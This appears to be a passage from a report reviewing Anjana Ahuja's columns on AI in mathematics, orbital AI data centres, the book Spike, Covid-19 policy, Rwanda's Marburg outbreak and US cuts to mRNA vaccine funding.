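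Vakil also fears that students will stop learning to think. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that test scores now form two peaks, with one group using AI to get past a point of confusion and another using it to do the homework. He compares the second group to someone who takes a forklift to the gym to lift the weights. Ahuja raised a similar question about training scientists when she discussed her column on Harvard's course of unsolved problems. But her Fields Medal column is about how many mathematicians there will be, and she doesn't consider how good they will be.

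Some evidence points the other way. Price got into research because of AI, and his collaborator on earlier Erdős problems was an undergraduate. New results can also create work for people. A week after the unit distance result, mathematicians used its ideas to settle a separate question, the sum-product problem. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study recalled finding in graduate school that others were much better than he was, and being happy to spend his life on the subject anyway. He expects people to keep doing mathematics for the same reason. That seems right about motivation, but it leaves open Vakil's point about who will pay them.

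Ahuja ends the column by asking whether AI might "subtract" from a profound human endeavour. The Riemann proof makes this a much more practical question than it was in 2025. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who helped organise the Leiden Declaration, an open letter on the responsible use of AI signed by more than 3,000 mathematicians, told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands doesn't become part of the literature. People still want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on it.

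In QOSHE's list, mathematics is the only science with a headline about its future under AI. None of the 47 headlines or standfirsts mentions papers written by AI or AI systems that act as scientists. The list starts too late to show whether she wrote about the October 2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, which both went to work on AI. Her column on the 2025 chemistry prize is about porous materials.

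### Data centres in space

In *What happens if AI data centres slip the 'surly bonds of earth'?* (December 2025), Ahuja writes about Project Suncatcher, Google's plan to put AI computing in orbit. A cluster of 81 solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips would process queries and beam the answers to Earth. Google plans to launch two test satellites in 2027 with the satellite company Planet. She treats the plan as proof that the race to power AI has become unrealistic.

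Most of her objections concern crowding. To get near-constant sunlight, the satellites would fly about 650km up, in what the space scientist Mojtaba Akhavan-Tafti calls the most congested route in low Earth orbit. They would be only 100 to 200 metres apart, so one collision could destroy a satellite and throw it into its neighbours. The debris could then hit other spacecraft and create more debris, in a chain reaction known as the Kessler effect that could make the orbit unusable. More than 1.2mn pieces of debris over 1cm across are already in orbit, each big enough to cause catastrophic damage. Astronomers also object to more satellites because they show up in telescope images and can leak radio signals into protected frequencies.

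Her other objections are about engineering and cost. Radiation degrades chips and corrupts data, and Google's paper gives little detail on how anyone would repair or remove broken satellites. Microsoft lowered a data centre into the sea off Scotland in 2018 and has reportedly given up the idea. She adds that power seems to cost roughly the same in space as on land. This is a weak objection, because Google could still choose space for other reasons if the costs were equal. She doesn't mention cooling, although a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and must radiate it into space.

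Ahuja also says that AI's demand for energy, "by the industry's own estimates, cannot be met within planetary boundaries", but she cites no estimate. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* points out that companies can power data centres on the ground with their own solar panels and batteries, at a higher price. Their problem is getting cheap power soon enough in places that will accept data centres, and Ahuja's own list of planning hurdles and local opposition describes that better than her claim about planetary boundaries.

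Her doubts about scale look sound. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), estimates that a complete orbital data centre would probably need more than a hundred launches, and many more each year to replace old satellites. There were about 300 launches worldwide in 2025. The briefing's case for trying is that sunlight above the atmosphere can be several times stronger than on the ground.

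Ahuja was worried about 81 data-centre satellites, when nearly 16,000 satellites of every kind were in orbit. Companies have become more ambitious since her column. Elon Musk expects space to be the cheapest place to run AI within three years, a timetable that satellite executives and researchers called highly ambitious in the Financial Times' *'The race is on'*. A Chinese project has already run a language model on a constellation of 12 satellites. In early 2026 Musk's company SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, according to Forethought.

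## What does she say about pandemics and biosecurity?

Ahuja's main complaint is that governments let their defences against disease run down between outbreaks and then ignore the people who warn them. In 2020 she directed this complaint at Britain, China and the World Health Organization (WHO). Since 2025 she has mainly criticised American vaccine policy. *Spike*, the book she wrote with Jeremy Farrar, has a similar message about Britain, but it is Farrar's first-person account, so its opinions aren't necessarily hers.

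### Spike

In *Spike*, Farrar and Ahuja ask whether the British government followed the science during the pandemic, as ministers said it did. The book came out in July 2021, with an updated edition the next year. Farrar was well placed to judge because he sat on SAGE, the scientific committee that advised ministers during the crisis. According to the Royal Society, the book also draws on interviews with other scientists and political figures.

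Farrar's answer is mostly no. McKee (2021) sets out his criticisms in *Martin McKee on “Spike”*. Farrar describes an "atmosphere of chaos" in government and says the country's top civil servant, Mark Sedwill, was "absent in that role". Running the civil service should have been a full-time job, but Sedwill was also national security adviser. Ministers set up the testing and contact-tracing system without using local public health teams, and Farrar calls the choice of Dido Harding to run it a "grave error". He blames the health secretary, Matt Hancock, for the high death toll in care homes. He is angriest about the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter from October 2020 that proposed shielding vulnerable people while everyone else lived normally. He says its supporters' views, and Boris Johnson's willingness to listen to them, caused unnecessary deaths.

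Farrar defends SAGE against critics who accused it of wanting to let the virus spread until enough people were immune. He says the committee never advocated this and that he would have resigned if it had. He suspects the idea came from the Behavioural Insights Team in Downing Street. He is hardly neutral about his own committee, but he also criticises himself. He admits that he shared the general disbelief at the idea of ordering Europeans to stay at home, and he wonders whether scientists who kept advising such a dysfunctional government were complicit in the results.

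McKee joked that the official inquiry might report by the end of the decade. Its findings on political decisions, published in November 2025, support much of Farrar's account. The inquiry found a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government and called the response "too little, too late".

The book also describes Farrar's early concern that the virus may have come from a laboratory. In late January 2020, some virologists thought parts of its genome looked engineered. Farrar was alarmed enough to use a separate phone for the most sensitive conversations. After more analysis, the virologists decided that a natural origin was much more likely, and Farrar came to agree. "I had put two and two together and made five," he writes, in a passage that Million Dollar Literature's *Spike* (2022) reproduces from a Guardian review.

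The reviewer calls the laboratory idea a "conspiracy theory", which is too dismissive. The WHO's expert group on the origins of the virus concluded in June 2025 that the evidence favours a jump from animals, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China hadn't shared the necessary data. Ahuja helped Farrar tell this story, but he was the one who had the suspicion and then changed his mind.

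*Spike* made the 2022 shortlists for the Royal Society's science book prize and the Orwell Prize for political writing. Most reviewers liked its frankness. A recommendation in Five Books' *Books by Jeremy Farrar* praises it for avoiding the usual clichés about truth against lies and for showing how messy the relationship between science and the state is. The promotional newspaper quotes in LoveReading's *Spike Synopsis* are all glowing. One is from Debora MacKenzie, who called the book "Urgent and fascinating" in the Guardian, a year after Ahuja praised MacKenzie's book on the pandemic.

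McKee agrees with most of the book but has two reservations. He says Farrar's advice to reduce inequality and repair the system of government is political, even if Farrar doesn't concede it. He is also surprised that Farrar still trusted Johnson to support a Global Pandemic Radar, a planned international system for spotting new diseases. McKee was himself a critic of the official response, as a member of Independent SAGE, a rival group of scientists that held its meetings in public.

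### Her own views during the pandemic

A year before *Spike*, Ahuja had criticised Britain's response in terms at least as harsh as anything McKee quotes from Farrar. In *How to stop a pandemic* (2020), an essay for the New Statesman, she reviewed MacKenzie's book and another by Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. She blamed "hubris or incompetence" for Britain's failures and called its roughly 65,000 excess deaths at that point "optional".

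Ahuja thought governments had plenty of warning. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which raised worrying questions about whether the country was ready. In October 2019 academics at Johns Hopkins University simulated the spread of a mild coronavirus, and the officials taking part found there was little their departments could do. Countries that had lived through Sars in 2002-03, such as China and Vietnam, generally did better against Covid-19, and she suggests that they knew the danger of complacency.

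Ahuja attributes the complacency, paradoxically, to successful prevention. When health officials stop a disease, the public never sees the disaster they prevented and begins to doubt that there was ever a danger. She adds that some anti-vaccine rhetoric works the same way. She cites the 2009 swine flu pandemic as a threat that seemed to fizzle out, leaving countries with stockpiles of unused vaccine.

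She also criticised China for hiding for too long that the virus could pass between people. According to modelling she cited, shutting down Wuhan a week earlier and banning travel before the Chinese New Year could have cut the country's epidemic by 67%. The WHO can't send investigators into a country without an invitation, and in her view Beijing's came too late. "It is nobody's job to join the viral dots and act," she wrote. She pointed out that Horton's attack on Western governments could be read as excusing both China and the WHO.

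MacKenzie's most radical proposal was a binding "Pathogens Treaty" that would allow surprise inspections and require countries to monitor dangerous germs as strictly as nuclear material. Ahuja was sympathetic to MacKenzie's plea to think about such questions during the crisis, before people forgot, but she didn't endorse the treaty. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it doesn't provide for surprise inspections. Ahuja thought Donald Trump's first withdrawal from the WHO was one of the least comprehensible things a leader had done in a pandemic. Joe Biden reversed it before it took effect, but Trump ordered another on his first day back in office in January 2025.

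Ahuja also wrote a column on the ethics of pandemic research that discussed human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine faster. She told The Oxford Blue that such trials raise the questions of whether to pay volunteers and whether payment exploits them.

In the same interview she said her two most important conversations early in the pandemic were with people who weren't scientists. A supermarket worker said she wouldn't send her children to school because Eton had closed, and if school wasn't safe enough for the boys there, it wasn't safe enough for her children. Someone else feared that ethnic minorities would be used as guinea pigs for the vaccine. That fear went back to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Ahuja says both conversations shaped how she wrote about the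 pandemic.

### Marburg in Rwanda

In October 2024 Ahuja wrote about an outbreak in Rwanda of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Marburg circulates in fruit bats, spreads between people through body fluids, and has killed about half of those infected in past outbreaks. Rwanda had never had a case before it declared the outbreak on 27 September, according to SSHAP's *Key considerations* (2024), a briefing for people working on the response. By 14 October there were 62 reported cases and 15 deaths.

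The outbreak then slowed, and Rwanda had only four more cases and no more deaths by the start of November, according to Michigan Public's *An 'unprecedented' good news story about a deadly viral outbreak* (2024). Doctors had put some patients on ventilators and later taken them off alive, which the head of the WHO believed was a first for Marburg in Africa. Devex's *In the wake of its outbreak, Rwanda is examining its Marburg survivors* reports that the outbreak ended in December, after less than three months, and that people saw the response as a blueprint for other countries.

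The final death rate was 23%. A summary in NEJM Clinician suggests why other countries may find that hard to match. The virus spread in two large city hospitals, and 51 of the 66 patients were health workers. Their median age was 32. Patients like these are probably stronger than average and get treatment sooner than people in a remote village would. Still, Rwanda acted quickly on a threat it had never faced, which Ahuja had accused much richer countries of failing to do in 2020.

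### Kennedy and mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognise it. To make a vaccine against a new virus, a manufacturer mainly has to change the instructions. This can be done quickly, which makes the technology valuable in a pandemic. *RFK Jr’s ‘ill-informed nonsense’ forfeits America’s mRNA vaccine leadership* (Fraser, 2025) points out that regulators cleared Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine just 11 months after scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence.

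In March 2025 Ahuja warned that the American government might abandon mRNA technology. According to a summary of her column on the blog Awesome Capital, *Government Funding For mRNA Technology Is Being Scrutinized* (2025), she described an experimental mRNA vaccine for pancreatic cancer that had produced immune responses lasting up to four years in some patients and seemed to make the cancer less likely to return. Meanwhile, according to a report in Nature, officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, were informally advising scientists to remove mentions of mRNA from their grant applications.

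According to the standfirst in QOSHE's list, the damage is done once researchers start to wonder whether their government might "pull the rug from under them". That means the government can do harm without cancelling anything, because a scientist who expects a cut may choose another subject. Ahuja had already written in February that academics shouldn't censor themselves in advance, even though it might be tempting.

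Her July column was about Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary, described in the headline as "a shot in the arm for the anti-vaccine movement". It appeared three weeks after he dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee. According to the standfirst, the United States seemed to be turning its back on a scientific consensus that had "relegated several diseases to history".

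Five weeks later, on 5 August, Kennedy's department announced that it would wind down nearly two dozen mRNA projects on infectious diseases, as Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports. Fraser puts the cancelled funding at $500mn. The money came from BARDA, a federal agency that develops defences against pandemics and biological attacks, so this was a cut to biosecurity even by a narrow definition. Officials cited concerns about safety and effectiveness, but scientists told Science News that these were factually wrong. The Covid-19 vaccines' protection against infection faded within months, but their protection against severe illness lasted longer.

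The government did make cuts in August, but to vaccines for infectious diseases, whereas Ahuja's main example was a cancer vaccine. Cancer researchers are still worried. Undark (2026) reports the argument that the two kinds of vaccine can't be separated, because they share factories, methods and expertise. Elizabeth Jaffee of Johns Hopkins, who uses mRNA in her cancer research, fears she may have to end clinical trials if she loses her funding.

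Other countries may pick up some of the work, and Fraser thinks New Zealand could be one of them. In a 2026 opinion article in Fortune, an mRNA researcher with industry ties notes that the European regulator approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, while the American regulator refused to review an application for one despite a trial of 40,000 people. If that continues, the technology will survive, but Americans may get it later than Europeans.

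### Misinformation and free speech

Ahuja's column of 12 September 2025 is about the blurred line between free speech and medical misinformation. According to the standfirst, transparency is the way to calm public fears about vaccines. Later that month she criticised Trump for promoting an unproven link between the common painkiller Tylenol and neurological disorders, and in November she offered tips for resisting "the anti-science lurch".

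In her interview with The Oxford Blue, she was less hopeful about what openness can do. She said that ten years ago most people agreed on basic facts about vaccines, but now they "pick the facts they want", with help from content creators and grifters. Someone will see a claim online that the Covid-19 vaccine lets Bill Gates alter people's DNA, and believe it. Whenever she wrote in favour of vaccines during the pandemic, "the anti-vax crowd came out in force". She chose "Vaccines don't work" as the scientific myth she would most like people to stop believing.

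Transparency seems unlikely to win over people who have already made up their minds. It probably has a better chance with someone like the person who raised Tuskegee with her, whose distrust came from something researchers had done and concealed.

### Laboratories and AI

Ahuja's known columns treat biosecurity mainly as a matter of public health and science policy. The headlines and standfirsts from January 2025 to February 2026 don't mention bird flu, the pandemic agreement or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). They don't mention AI and biological weapons either. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) cites a September 2026 FT news report that technology companies were scrambling to reduce the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism, but it doesn't connect that report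 with Ahuja.
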